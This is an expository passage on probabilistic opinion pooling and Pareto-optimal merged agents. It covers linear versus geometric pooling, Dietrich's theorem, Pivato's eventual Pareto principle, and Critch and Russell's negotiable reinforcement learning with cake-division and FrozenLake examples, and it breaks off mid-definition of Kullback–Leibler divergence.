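A group that averages its members' probabilities again after seeing the evidence can be certain to lose money. Before seeing the evidence, it would pay $75 for a ticket that pays $100 if H is true, with a refund if E doesn't appear. It gives E a probability of 0.6, so it would also pay $4.45 for a second ticket that pays $7.42 if E appears. If E doesn't appear, the group gets its $75 back but loses the $4.45. If E does appear, the group now values the first ticket at only $67.58. If it sells at that price, it loses $7.42 on the first ticket, which cancels the payout from the second and leaves the group down $4.45.

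Geometric pooling avoids the problem. It gives each state s the probability

p₀(s) = c · p₁(s)^b₁ · … · pₙ(s)^bₙ,

where the belief weights b₁, …, bₙ add up to 1 and the constant c makes the probabilities add up to 1. With equal weights, both H and not-H get √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4 before rescaling, so the pool starts at 0.5 and updates to 0.75.

Updating first also gives 0.75. This is easiest to see with odds, the probability of H divided by the probability of not-H. Ann's odds are 4 and Bob's are 1/4. The pooled odds are the square root of their product, which is 1. The evidence is three times as likely if H is true, so it triples Ann's odds to 12 and Bob's to 3/4. The pooled odds are then 3, which is a probability of 0.75. Statisticians call a pooling rule *externally Bayesian* if pooling before updating gives the same result as pooling after, for any evidence whose likelihoods the members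 agree on.

Linear pooling can also give 0.75 both ways if the evidence changes the belief weights. Ann gave E a probability of 0.78 and Bob gave it 0.42. If we multiply each member's belief weight by that number and rescale, Ann's weight rises to 0.65 and Bob's falls to 0.35. The new average is 0.65 × 0.92 + 0.35 × 0.43, or 0.75. The general formula is

new bᵢ = bᵢ pᵢ(E) / Σⱼ bⱼ pⱼ(E).

When Bayes' rule is applied to an average of the members' beliefs, each member's view acts as a hypothesis, and weight shifts towards members who gave the evidence a higher probability. The next section covers a theorem about joint policies in which utility weights change in the same way.

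This shift can make the merged agent change a forecast in response to evidence that every member considers irrelevant to it. Suppose Ann gives the home team a 0.8 chance of winning in each of two football matches, Bob gives it 0.2 in each, and both think the results are independent. With equal weights, the linear pool gives each home win a probability of 0.5. If the home team wins the first match, neither Ann nor Bob changes their forecast for the second, but Ann's belief weight rises to 0.8, so the pool's probability of a home win in the second match rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

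Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, list this failure to preserve independence among the objections to linear pooling, though they doubt that a group should preserve every independence its members believe in. Here the change seems sensible, because the first result is some evidence that Ann is the better forecaster. The geometric pool stays at 0.5 for the second match. Its belief weights are fixed, so it learns about the world but not about which member to trust. (Whether shifting weights favour the most accurate member in the long run is a separate question.)

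### Dietrich's theorem

In *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, Dietrich (2021) makes correct updating a requirement of group rationality. Earlier work by Mongin and by Gilboa and colleagues took preferences as fixed, so its theorems could not cover learning. Dietrich instead studies rules that turn any collection of members' preferences into group preferences. The members and the group all maximise expected utility, each with one probability distribution and a state-independent utility function. He assumes that at least one state is always considered possible by every member.

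Dietrich then imposes three axioms. *Dynamic rationality* requires that when every member learns that some event has occurred, the group's new preferences are its old preferences updated on that event. *Minimal Pareto* requires that if the members assign the same probability to every event and are all indifferent between two acts, the group is indifferent between them too. *Continuity* rules out sudden jumps in the group's preferences when the members' preferences change gradually.

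If there are at least three states, the only rules that satisfy all three axioms are *linear-geometric*. Under such a rule, the group's utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and its belief is a geometric pool of their beliefs.

Dietrich illustrates the theorem with another version of the duel. The first man is stronger in one state, the second man is stronger in another, and in a third they are equally strong but the second man has a better weapon. The first man wins only in the first state. He gives the three states probabilities of 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, while his opponent gives them 0.15, 0.15 and 0.70. The first man has the same utilities as before, but the second doesn't mind dying, so losing is worth 0 to him. Both men then learn that the second man does not have a better weapon. The table shows how much the duel is worth to each man and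 to two groups that weight the men equally. Not fighting is worth 0 to everyone.

| | Value of the duel before the news | Value after the news |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First man | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Second man | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Group with linear pooling | −0.75 | −0.19 |
| Group with geometric pooling | −0.74 | 0.01 |

The linear group would value the duel at 0.08 if it updated its original belief on the news that the second man has no better weapon. So it plans beforehand to fight in that case. But when the news comes, it averages the men's new beliefs, values the duel at −0.19 and abandons the plan. The geometric group makes the same plan and carries it out. Dietrich notes that if a group reverses its plans, someone could manipulate it by delaying the information it receives.

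The proof for utilities relies on Harsanyi's theorem. Learning changes people's beliefs but not their utilities, so under dynamic rationality it doesn't change the group's utility function either. We can get from any collection of beliefs to any other through a few steps in which everyone either learns something or goes back to what they believed before learning it. The group's utility function therefore can't depend on beliefs, so we can find it by applying Harsanyi's theorem to the case where all members have the same beliefs.

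Suppose everyone learns that either state s or state t is true. Updating doesn't change anyone's odds between the two, including the group's. Once all other states are ruled out, the group's odds can depend only on the members' odds, so they depended only on those odds before the update too.

Now take a third state, r. Anyone's odds of r against t are their odds of r against s multiplied by their odds of s against t. The function that turns members' odds into group odds must therefore preserve multiplication. The only continuous functions that do this raise each member's odds to some power and multiply the results. These powers are the belief weights, and they must add up to 1, or the group would reject a belief that all its members shared. This argument needs the third state. With only two states, members who learn an event learn either nothing or which state is true, so linear pooling also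 satisfies the axioms.

The theorem is consistent with the success of linear pooling when belief weights change, because Dietrich's rules can use only the members' current preferences. He notes that letting the weights vary with those preferences doesn't make linear pooling dynamically rational, unless one member has all the weight. Ann's 0.92 and Bob's 0.43 might be their views after seeing E, in which case the pool should be 0.75, or their initial views, in which case an equal linear pool is 0.68. To distinguish these cases, the merged agent has to remember how probable each member found the evidence.

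A merged agent with such a memory can use linear pooling and still update correctly. In effect, it averages the members' beliefs once, at the start, and then updates without consulting them again. The argument from dynamic rationality therefore applies only to groups that keep asking their members for new opinions. Many committees do this, because their members change their minds after discussions that nobody could treat as events with definite prior probabilities. Geometric pooling has an advantage for these groups.

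### How much of the Pareto principle survives

Minimal Pareto applies only when members agree about the probability of everything. Before the news, the geometric group refuses a duel that both men want, and few people would object to that. But geometric pooling can also override a preference that all members share even when they agree on the relevant probabilities, so it violates the restricted principle of Gilboa and colleagues.

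For example, Ann and Bob both think there is a 50% chance that a new railway will open on time. Ann thinks there is a 40% chance that storms will delay it and a 10% chance that strikes will, and Bob reverses these numbers. A geometric pool with equal weights gives the three states 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2 before rescaling, so the probability that the railway opens on time becomes 0.5/0.9, or about 56%. The merged agent would therefore rather have a prize that depends on the railway opening on time than a 53% chance of the same prize on a roulette wheel, although Ann and Bob both prefer the wheel.

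Dietrich thinks agreement about odds can itself be spurious. He imagines a group whose members all want Britain to stay in the European Union because they believe leaving would harm the economy. Some believe this because they think government advisers predicted the harm and were right. Others think the advisers denied it and were wrong. They agree about the economy only because they disagree about both what the advisers said and how reliable the advisers were. Minimal Pareto excludes such cases because it requires agreement about the advisers too.

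This is a good reason not to automatically accept odds that everyone agrees on, but it doesn't show that geometric pooling changes those odds in the right direction. In the railway example, Ann and Bob's disagreement about what might delay the railway makes the merged agent more confident that it will open on time. If they have seen the same evidence and just have different hunches, their disagreement is no obvious reason for optimism.

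Dietrich conjectures that no well-behaved rule can satisfy both dynamic rationality and the restricted principle unless one member determines all the group's beliefs. The restricted principle leads to linear pooling and dynamic rationality leads to geometric pooling, and the two coincide for all beliefs only if one member has all the belief weight. Even then, the members could still share influence over the group's utility function.

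### How to divide the states

The railway example also illustrates a common objection to geometric pooling, which is that the result depends on how the states are divided. If the states distinguish only between "on time" and "late", the pool gives the railway a 50% chance of opening on time. Dividing "late" into two causes raises this to 56%, although neither Ann nor Bob has changed their mind. A manager could therefore improve the forecast by adding more causes of delay for them to disagree about.

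Linear pooling prevents this kind of manipulation because the pooled probability of an event depends only on the members' probabilities for that event. Dietrich and List report a theorem published by Aczél and Wagner (1980) and McConway (1981). It states that if there are more than two states, linear pooling is the only method that has this property and also adopts any belief all members share.

A drawback of this property is that each member must have the same belief weight on every topic. Suppose Ann is a meteorologist and Bob knows the unions. If the group used Ann's 40% for storms, Bob's 40% for strikes and their shared 50% for opening on time, its probabilities would add up to 130%. Dietrich and List also see no reason why the group's probability for "snow or wind" should depend only on the members' probabilities for that combination, rather than on what they think about snow and wind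 separately.

Dietrich has two replies to the objection about dividing states. The first is that an ideally rational agent has beliefs about states that already include every relevant detail, so nobody can divide them further. This may be enough for an economist who wants to know whether a rational group is possible in principle, but Dietrich recognises that real groups have to work with rougher descriptions. His second reply is that people themselves change their estimates when someone points out possibilities they hadn't considered. A linear pool of their beliefs would then change too.

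The second reply shows that linear pooling isn't completely stable. Still, a linear pool changes only if some member's estimate changes, whereas a geometric pool can change when nobody's does. A group that uses geometric pooling should therefore agree on the list of states before anyone knows which list would favour them.

### When one member rules something out

If any member with a positive belief weight gives a state a probability of zero, the geometric pool does too. No later evidence can change this, because updating only multiplies the zero by another number. If Ann gives H a probability of 0.8 and Bob gives it zero, an equal linear pool gives it 0.4, which evidence can still raise. Very small probabilities have nearly the same effect as zero in a geometric pool. If Bob instead gives H one chance in a million, an equal geometric pool gives it only about 0.2%. If every state gets a probability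 of zero from at least one such member, the geometric pool is undefined.

Dietrich assumes that there is always a state no member rules out, which excludes this last case. He argues that nobody can have conclusive evidence against the truth, so a rational person never assigns the true state zero probability. If people assign zero probability only to states their evidence rules out, the group should rule out those states too.

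The earlier urn example, in which two people each secretly drew a white ball, supports this reply. Each has ruled out the states in which their own ball was black, so a geometric pool over the possible pairs of balls leaves only the state in which both were white. It therefore correctly assigns a 100% chance to the number of white balls being even, while a linear pool assigns only a 10% chance.

The whole group can thus learn of one member's discovery through that member's veto. Dietrich proves that his theorem still holds if the group must also update correctly when only one member learns of an event, as long as every member has a positive belief weight.

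However, this works only if the states describe the evidence. Suppose that in the first example Ann sees E but Bob doesn't. If the states record whether E appeared, Ann rules out the states in which it didn't, and the geometric pool gives H a probability of 0.75, just as if both had seen the evidence. If the states record only whether H is true, the pool combines Ann's 0.92 with Bob's original 0.2 and gives 0.63.

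When the states leave out the members' private evidence, Dietrich and List favour *multiplicative pooling*, which multiplies the members' probabilities without raising them to fractional powers. Suppose Ann and Bob both start with a probability of 0.5 for H, and each sees an independent piece of evidence that is three times as likely if H is true as if it is false. Each moves to 0.75, and linear and geometric pooling also give 0.75. But someone who had seen both pieces of evidence would have odds of 3 × 3 = 9, or a probability of 0.9, which is what multiplicative pooling gives. If Ann and Bob had seen the same piece of evidence, multiplying would count it twice, and geometric pooling would be better.

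None of this helps with a member who stubbornly gives a state a probability of zero. The group can require everyone to give every state a positive probability, but the member can then choose one in a million, which can still sharply lower the pooled probability. Geometric pooling is therefore safest when members can explain to one another why they ruled a state out.

Elkin and Pettigrew survey such methods in *Opinion Pooling* and conclude that no single one suits every occasion. One alternative they discuss is to keep a set of probabilities. For Ann and Bob, the set could contain every weighted average of their beliefs, so the probability of H would range from 0.2 to 0.8. After they see E, the range is 0.43 to 0.92, whether the group updates each average or averages Ann's and Bob's updated beliefs. The order doesn't matter because the group hasn't committed to particular belief weights.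 But it may then be unable to rank the acts it has to choose between.

### Agreement that survives the evidence

Evidence can also help decide which of the members' agreements a merged agent should respect. Pivato (2022), in *Bayesian social aggregation with accumulating evidence*, considers a world that unfolds as a random process. The members disagree about the probabilities that govern it and update their beliefs as they observe it. Pivato's *eventual Pareto* principle applies only to preferences that remain stable in the long run as evidence comes in.

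Suppose the duellists could first watch a long series of practice bouts between them. A long enough record would probably change at least one man's mind about fighting, and the principle would then not cover their agreement. But if everyone prefers one guaranteed outcome to another, no evidence about the process will change that.

Pivato proves that eventual Pareto requires the merged agent to maximise a weighted sum of the members' utilities but hardly restricts its beliefs. They need only satisfy a condition that Pivato and Tchouante call "concordance", which means roughly that there are some possibilities nobody has ruled out. This resembles Dietrich's assumption about states, but Pivato's theorem doesn't require geometric pooling. The merged agent could use a linear pool, a geometric pool or the forecasts of an outside expert.

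So a group that has to decide tomorrow about the railway can't get a forecast from Pivato's theorem. Pivato and Tchouante want to keep questions of belief separate from questions of welfare, so they regard this freedom as an advantage over Dietrich's approach.

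## The joint policy that no member would trade away

Members who disagree about a forecast may still agree on a plan for each outcome. Before the election, Ines and Tomas could tell their agent what to plant if the mayor wins and what to plant if she loses. The agent then doesn't need to know how likely she is to win, because it waits for the result before planting.

Three papers study a merged agent that observes and acts many times, following a plan that can't be improved for one member without making another worse off. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) proved the main theorem, that the agent must judge each member's interests by that member's own beliefs and must shift weight over time towards the members whose beliefs better predicted its observations. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) restated the theorem with a more detailed proof, and *Negotiable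 Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) added an experiment.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Critch worked, announced the result in *New paper*. MIRI hoped that rival AI developers could use such methods to find joint policies they would all prefer to a race.

### Policies and models

A *policy* is a rule for choosing an agent's actions. For every possible history of what the agent has observed and done so far, it gives a probability for each available action. The agent can also toss a coin at the start, remember the result, and follow one of two policies from then on.

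Each member judges a policy with a model of the world called a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. "Partially observable" means that the agent may not see the true state of the world, only observations that depend on it. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. The model contains

- the possible states, with a probability for each being the first,
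- the actions available to the agent,
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action,
- the observations the agent can make, with their probabilities in each state,
- the number of steps, and
- the member's utility for each possible sequence of states.

For example, two owners might share a delivery robot. The state includes the robot's position and whether the road is icy, and the observations come from the robot's camera. One owner may think the road is usually icy, while the other thinks the camera often mistakes water for ice.

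The members' models must have the same actions, observations and number of steps, so that every member can evaluate the same policies. Everything else can differ, even the list of states. Each member's utility function is defined over whole sequences of states, so a member can care about things that a step-by-step score would miss, such as whether the robot visits two places in the right order.

Member i's model gives every policy π an expected utility, EUᵢ(π). A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy gives some member a higher expected utility without giving another a lower one. The members judge this ex ante, before the agent has observed or done anything. In an interview with Filan (2020), Critch gave a practical reason to want such a policy. Each member can leave the negotiation if some alternative looks better, so if the members could improve the plan for one of them without making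 the others worse off and don't, they risk losing that member needlessly.

The theorem assumes that the members have *common knowledge* of the policy and of one another's beliefs, meaning that they all know these things, know that the others know them, and so on. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that Bayesian agents who start from the same prior cannot disagree when their beliefs are common knowledge. The members do disagree, so they must have had different priors.

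Critch finds different priors realistic, because genes and culture shape people's beliefs long before they meet the people they will argue with. But the theorem assumes that the parties have common knowledge of their disagreement, and he told Filan that he doubts people in a dispute usually do. For example, two people might argue about whether losing privacy to AI systems would leave anyone distressed, and discover only after a long discussion that they mean different things by "distressed". Critch and Russell say it is enough that the disagreement persists and the agent cannot mediate it.

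This assumption matters most when one member is better informed. If Bob has seen evidence that Alice hasn't, she should want to hear about it before she accepts a policy, and Critch suggests that she might give up some weight in exchange for it. The theorem applies only after the members have finished such trades. It also assumes that they are perfect Bayesians, who change their beliefs only when they observe something. Real people also change their minds by thinking, and in the interview Critch called the framework's failure to account for this a "major shortcoming".

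### Dividing a cake

All three papers use the same example. Alice and Bob are about to receive a cake, and their robot will decide how to divide it. Each gets a utility of 0 from no cake, 20 from half and 30 from all of it. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Neither cares what colour it is.

If the robot splits the cake, each gets 20. Suppose instead that the robot gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this policy, and so does Bob. Both prefer this policy to splitting, although it is just a bet on the colour.

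A robot with fixed utility weights can't offer them this bet. Suppose it weights Alice's utility by r and Bob's by 1 − r, looks at the cake, and then maximises the weighted sum. Whatever the cake's colour, giving it all to Alice is worth 30r, splitting it is worth 20, and giving it all to Bob is worth 30(1 − r). If r is between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot splits every cake. Above that range Alice always gets the whole cake, and below it Bob does.

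When r is exactly 2/3, giving Alice the whole cake ties with splitting it, so the robot could use the colour to break the tie. But Bob would never get more than half, so he would expect at most 20. The same is true of Alice when r is 1/3. So for every r, at least one of them expects less than the 27 they would each expect from the bet. Pooling their beliefs first would make no difference, because the robot knows the colour by the time it decides.

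The robot can carry out the bet if its weights depend on what it sees. It multiplies each member's starting weight by the probability that member gave to the observed colour, and the result is the member's *priority weight*. With starting weights of 0.5 each, a red cake gives Alice a priority weight of 0.45 and Bob 0.05. Giving Alice the whole cake is then worth 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, splitting it is worth 10, and giving Bob the whole cake is worth 1.5, so Alice gets it. If the cake is green, the weights are reversed and Bob gets it.

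Other starting weights can lead to other policies. The table lists all the Pareto-optimal policies in which the robot doesn't toss a coin.

| If the cake is red | If it is green | Alice expects | Bob expects | Alice's starting weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All to Alice | All to Alice | 30 | 0 | Above 0.95 |
| All to Alice | Split | 29 | 18 | 0.82 to 0.95 |
| All to Alice | All to Bob | 27 | 27 | 0.18 to 0.82 |
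| Split | All to Bob | 18 | 29 | 0.05 to 0.18 |
| All to Bob | All to Bob | 0 | 30 | Below 0.05 |

The table omits always splitting the cake, because both members prefer the bet. It includes always giving the cake to Alice, so a Pareto optimal policy can ignore a member completely. The members would choose between the rows by bargaining.

A smaller disagreement may not lead to a bet. Suppose Alice is only 60% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 60% sure that it will be green. The bet now gives each of them an expected utility of 0.6 × 30 = 18, which is less than the 20 they get from splitting. With equal starting weights, a red cake gives Alice a priority weight of 0.3 and Bob 0.2. The weighted total is 9 if Alice gets the whole cake, 6 if Bob does, and 10 if they split it, so the robot splits the cake. It does the same if the cake is green.

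Splitting has this advantage because the first half of the cake is worth 20 to each member and the second half only 10. A member who bets half a cake risks losing 20 to gain 10, so both gain from betting only if each is more than two-thirds confident of winning. If half a cake were worth 15, they would gain from betting on any difference in belief.

With unequal starting weights, even the 60–40 disagreement can affect the result. Suppose Alice's starting weight is 0.6 and Bob's is 0.4. If the cake is red, their priority weights become 0.36 and 0.16, and Alice gets all of it. If it is green, both weights become 0.24, and they split it. Alice expects 26 from this policy and Bob expects 12. To give Alice 26 without using the colour, the robot would have to draw lots, with a 60% chance that she gets the whole cake and a 40% chance that they split it. Bob would then expect only 8.

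### Where the starting weights come from

The proof begins with the geometry that Harsanyi's theorem uses for lotteries. Each policy is a point on a graph, with Alice's expected utility on the horizontal axis and Bob's on the vertical axis, each calculated with that member's own beliefs. If the robot tosses a coin at the start to choose between two policies, the combined policy lies on the straight line between their points, because both members agree on the coin's odds. So the policies fill a convex figure, and the Pareto-optimal ones lie along its upper right edge. The five rows of the table are the corners of that edge.

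Every point on the edge touches a supporting line, and the slope of the line gives a pair of weights. So for every Pareto-optimal policy, there are starting weights w₁, …, wₙ, none of them negative, such that the policy maximises

w₁EU₁(π) + … + wₙEUₙ(π).

The geometric proof of Harsanyi's theorem failed when Ines and Tomas disagreed about the election, because it required the merged agent to evaluate the election act with a single probability. In this version, the merged agent instead uses each member's evaluation unchanged, and the members need to agree only about the coin.

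Conversely, if every weight is positive, a policy that maximises the weighted sum must be Pareto optimal, because any policy that was better for one member and no worse for the others would have a higher sum.

If a member has zero weight, a policy that maximises the weighted sum may not be Pareto optimal under the usual definition. Suppose Alice has all the weight and is certain that the cake will be red, and the robot can also throw cakes away. A policy of throwing away green cakes doesn't lower her expected utility, so it can maximise the weighted sum. But Bob would rather have the green cakes, and giving them to him wouldn't lower Alice's expected utility either. Critch avoids this exception with a weaker definition, under which a policy is Pareto optimal unless every member strictly prefers the same alternative.

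### From starting weights to priority weights

The weighted sum ranks complete policies, but it doesn't directly specify what the agent should do partway through one. To work this out, Critch imagines an agent that doesn't know which member's model is correct.

Imagine that someone tosses a weighted coin before the robot starts. It lands on "Alice" with probability w₁ and on "Bob" with probability w₂. If it lands on "Alice", the world behaves as Alice's model predicts, and only her utility counts. If it lands on "Bob", the same is true of Bob's model and utility. The robot never sees the coin. The expected utility of policy π is then

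w₁EU₁(π) + w₂EU₂(π),

which is the same sum as before. So finding a Pareto-optimal policy for two members with different beliefs is the same problem as finding the best policy for one agent in this mixed world. Desai and colleagues note that researchers in Bayesian reinforcement learning already use similar mixtures.

In the 1950s, Richard Bellman described a useful property of optimal policies for a single agent. After any history the agent could reach, its next action must maximise expected utility given that history, assuming it also acts optimally afterwards. This choice doesn't depend on what the agent would have done after some other history.

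The robot therefore needs the probability that the coin landed on each member's name, given its history. Suppose it has taken actions a₁, …, aₜ₋₁ and made observations o₁, …, oₜ. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the coin landed on member i is proportional to

wᵢ · Pᵢ(o₁, …, oₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁).

Member i's priority weight is its starting weight multiplied by the probability, under member i's model, of everything the robot has observed. This probability is conditional on the robot's actions, so members gain weight by predicting how the world responds to those actions, not by predicting the actions themselves.

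After history h, the robot must choose the action a that maximises

Σᵢ wᵢ · Pᵢ(o₁, …, oₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁) · EUᵢ(a | h).

Here EUᵢ(a | h) is the utility that member i expects, under their own beliefs updated on h, if the robot takes action a now and follows the policy afterwards. This expected utility depends on the robot's later choices, so the formula is a *recursion*, and we can solve for the policy by starting at the last step and working backwards. The theorem is that a policy is Pareto optimal exactly when it satisfies the recursion for some starting weights, apart from the exception for weights of zero.

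Suppose Alice and Bob receive a cake every day, and each one's total utility is the sum of their daily utilities. Alice thinks each cake has a 60% chance of being red rather than green, Bob thinks it has a 40% chance, and both think the colours of different cakes are independent. They start with equal priority weights. Each red cake multiplies the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each green cake divides it by 1.5.

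The robot gives a member a whole cake only if their priority weight is more than twice the other's. A lead of one red cake gives a ratio of 1.5, which isn't enough, but a lead of two gives 2.25. So the robot splits the cakes until one colour leads by two. The member who predicted that colour then gets whole cakes while the lead stays at two or more.

Both members prefer this to splitting every cake. On the second day, for example, Alice sees a 36% chance of two red cakes, a 48% chance of one of each colour and a 16% chance of two green ones. She expects 0.36 × 30 + 0.48 × 20 = 20.4 that day, and so does Bob. They disagree too little to bet on a single cake, but they gain from betting on a series.

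### When Harsanyi's rule returns

If the members share all their beliefs, they all assign the same probability to any given observation. Each observation therefore multiplies every member's weight by the same number, so the ratios between the weights never change. The members also use the same probabilities to calculate expected utility, so the robot maximises the expected value of w₁u₁ + … + wₙuₙ. Critch and Russell derive Harsanyi's formula this way, as a special case of their theorem.

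The ratios can also stay constant when beliefs differ. Suppose Alice and Bob agree about the colours of the cakes but disagree about whether eating cake will harm their health in twenty years. If the robot never observes their health, the ratio of the weights on their utilities does not change. The robot still uses each person's own medical opinion to decide how much cake is good for them.

If the members share a utility function but have different beliefs, the recursion gives a form of linear pooling. The starting weights act as belief weights, and Bayes' rule shifts them as it did when Ann and Bob pooled their football forecasts. If the members' utility functions also differ, the same weights must serve as both belief weights and utility weights, so a member who predicts well gains influence over what the agent pursues as well as what it expects.

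The weights don't always determine a unique policy. For example, Ines and Tomas might start with equal weights and have their agent plant the field after the election. If the mayor loses, the priority weights are 0.05 for Ines and 0.35 for Tomas, and the agent builds the stable. If the mayor wins, the weights are 0.45 and 0.15. The vineyard is then worth 0.45 × 10 = 4.5 and the orchard 0.45 × 8 + 0.15 × 6 = 4.5, so the agent could plant either.

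The siblings care how the agent breaks this tie. Before the election, Ines expects 9 and Tomas 7 if a win means the vineyard, but Ines expects 7.2 and Tomas 8.8 if it means the orchard. Geometrically, the supporting line touches a whole side of the figure rather than just a corner. Members who have negotiated a particular division of the benefits therefore need to specify more than their weights. Critch suggests changing the utility functions very slightly to curve the edge of the figure, so that each supporting line touches it at only one point.

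### Bets at every step

Critch and Russell compare a Pareto-optimal agent to someone who holds the stakes in a bet. Suppose two people disagree about whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959, and neither would base any important decision on it. If they bet $100, the person holding the money needs to know the year. The Pareto-optimal agent plays this role for every bet that the members would like to make and that its policy could settle. If its policy left out such a bet, adding it would improve the policy for both members, so the policy wouldn't be Pareto optimal.

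Members may therefore want their agent to investigate questions that don't otherwise interest them. Neither Alice nor Bob cares about the colour of the cake, but each is 90% confident of winning the bet, and so expects 7 more units of utility from it than from splitting the cake. Both would want the robot to inspect the cake in good light as long as doing so reduced each person's utility by less than 7 units.

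The cake bet is also a case of spurious unanimity. Alice wants the bet only if she thinks the probability of red is above 2/3, and Bob only if he thinks it is below 1/3. No shared belief would make them both want it, so it fails the no-betting test. The bet gives them a total utility of 30 whatever the colour, while splitting gives them 40, so the belief-neutral criterion with equal weights favours splitting.

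The theorem describes what follows if the members insist on a policy that is Pareto optimal by their own beliefs. It doesn't settle whether the robot should respect such agreements. Critch told Filan that he doesn't see the result as a recommendation, partly because a member can lose heavily through an honest mistake.

Critch also considers a more literal reading of the imaginary coin, in which each member's starting weight is the probability that the member is right about both how the world works and what is worth pursuing. When the robot saw a red cake, it would become more confident that Alice's utility function was correct. Critch thinks this reading is unnatural, since the coin is a fiction that ties facts to values. But he suggests that a person who mixed several outlooks this way might feel, as the weights shifted, that they were discovering the answer to a moral question.

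### Why the impossibility theorem doesn't apply

The robot gives both members positive weight and respects every preference they share between policies. This is consistent with the theorem that no merged agent can have these properties when beliefs and tastes both differ, because the theorem assumes that the merged agent has a single probability distribution and values an outcome the same in every state. The robot doesn't meet the second condition. In effect, it gives Alice's share nine times as much weight as Bob's if the cake is red, and a ninth as much if it is green, although neither member's tastes depend on the colour.

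The sum that the robot maximises is the objective W from the discussion of state-dependent utility, which values an act for each member using that member's own beliefs. Here an act is a policy, and a state is a complete description of how the world would respond to each possible action. W ranks whole policies, and the robot uses the recursion to carry out the best policy one step at a time.

The agent in the mixed world has an ordinary probability distribution. With equal starting weights, it gives a red cake a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. But its utility function is still state-dependent, because its utility depends on how the imaginary coin landed, and the coin is now part of the state.

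The probability is also arbitrary, because the starting weights depend on the scale of the utilities. If we double all of Alice's utilities, the starting weights that lead to the same policy are 1/3 for her and 2/3 for Bob. The probability of a red cake then becomes 1/3 × 0.9 + 2/3 × 0.1, or about 0.37, although the robot behaves as before.

The robot has no reason to depart from its original policy, unlike the group in Dietrich's duel, which reverses its plan when news arrives. The robot maximises the expected utility of one agent in the mixed world, and such an agent still wants to follow its plan after any observation. But this consistency depends on keeping the starting weights. If Alice and Bob chose a new policy with equal weights after seeing a red cake, neither would doubt its colour and they would split it, so Bob would gain from renegotiating.

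### The grid-world experiment

Desai and colleagues built a simple version of the merged agent in FrozenLake, a standard test environment in which an agent moves north, south, east or west across a grid. They added two goals. The first member wants the agent to reach goal 1 and believes every move succeeds. The second wants it to reach goal 2 and believes the ice is slippery, so that each move has a 20% chance of taking the agent to the wrong neighbouring square.

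The agent can see its own position, so it is unsure only about which member's model is correct. Its starting weights are its initial probabilities for the two models. Desai and colleagues calculated its policy with point-based value iteration, which finds good actions for a sample of possible beliefs, here 331, and uses these to choose actions for other beliefs.

In the first test, every move succeeded. The agent initially headed for goal 2, in the top right corner, but after eight moves it turned downwards, towards goal 1. The first member had given each success a probability of 1, and the second had given it 0.8. The eight successes therefore multiplied the second member's priority weight by 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, and left the first member's unchanged.

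In the second test, the ice was slippery, and the agent slipped on its first move. The first member had considered this impossible, so its priority weight immediately fell to zero, and the agent went to goal 2.

The two tests differ so much because of the beliefs the members start with. A successful move is only weak evidence against slippery ice, but a single slip refutes the belief that every move succeeds. A member who is certain of something therefore risks losing all influence over the agent at once, and no later observation can raise that member's priority weight from zero.

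Desai and colleagues also examined how the losing member would feel about the agreement as the agent carried it out. This matters because, as Critch and Russell note, the members have to be willing to keep to the contract after it settles their bets. From each point on the agent's path, Desai and colleagues ran 100 simulations using the losing member's model and averaged the rewards to estimate what that member would expect.

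In the first test, the second member expected a good chance of success until the agent turned towards goal 1, when that member's expected reward fell sharply. In the second test, the first member's expectations collapsed after the first slip. So a member who is losing the bets may remain content for some time, because the agent's behaviour hasn't changed yet and the member still believes the ice will soon prove slippery. The member is tempted to leave when the agent visibly changes course.

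The experiment illustrates the theorem but hardly tests it, since the agent's behaviour follows from the mathematics if the calculation is accurate enough. It does show that existing planning software can find such a policy for a small problem. The anonymous reviewers for the machine-learning conference NIPS (2018) liked the idea, and one called the paper "conceptually genius", but they wanted more experiments. One pointed out that the grid had very few states and that the agent could see its true position, so the experiment left out the hidden states the theory was designed to handle.

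The same reviewer objected to the words "reinforcement learning" in the title. A reinforcement learner improves its behaviour by trying actions and receiving rewards, whereas this agent knew both members' models from the start and calculated what to do. The reviewer also thought that members would often be unable to state precise probabilities, and suggested models that allow imprecise ones. Critch had already listed a related problem in 2017, which is that people find it notoriously difficult to write down their utility functions. A practical system would therefore have to learn the members' utilities, and probably their beliefs too, before calculating a policy.

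## Whether the weights follow predictive accuracy

In the FrozenLake test, eight successful moves cut one member's priority weight to about a sixth of its starting value. The mathematics supports a narrower claim than that a merged agent ends up serving whoever predicts best, though this result may suggest as much and Filan introduces his interview with Critch in similar terms.

It follows from the definition of a priority weight that the ratio of two members' priority weights is

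(w₁ / w₂) · P₁(o₁, …, oₜ) / P₂(o₁, …, oₜ),

where both probabilities take the agent's actions as given. The second fraction is the *likelihood ratio*, which statisticians use to measure how strongly data favour one model over another. It covers only what this agent observes, and it compares the members with each other, not with the truth.

### How fast the ratio moves

Suppose Alice and Bob share a delivery robot that checks each morning whether the road is icy. The road has a 60% chance of being icy each morning, independent of other mornings. Alice gives ice a probability of 0.6 every morning and Bob gives it 0.5. They start with equal weights. Each icy morning multiplies the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each clear morning multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

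Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. An icy morning adds 0.182 to the logarithm of the ratio and a clear one subtracts 0.223, so the average change is 0.6 × 0.182 − 0.4 × 0.223, or about 0.02 per morning. After 100 mornings, 60 of them icy, the logarithm is about 2 and the ratio is about 7.5.

The general formula for this drift uses the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. If q is the true distribution of an observation and p is a member's distribution, the divergence is

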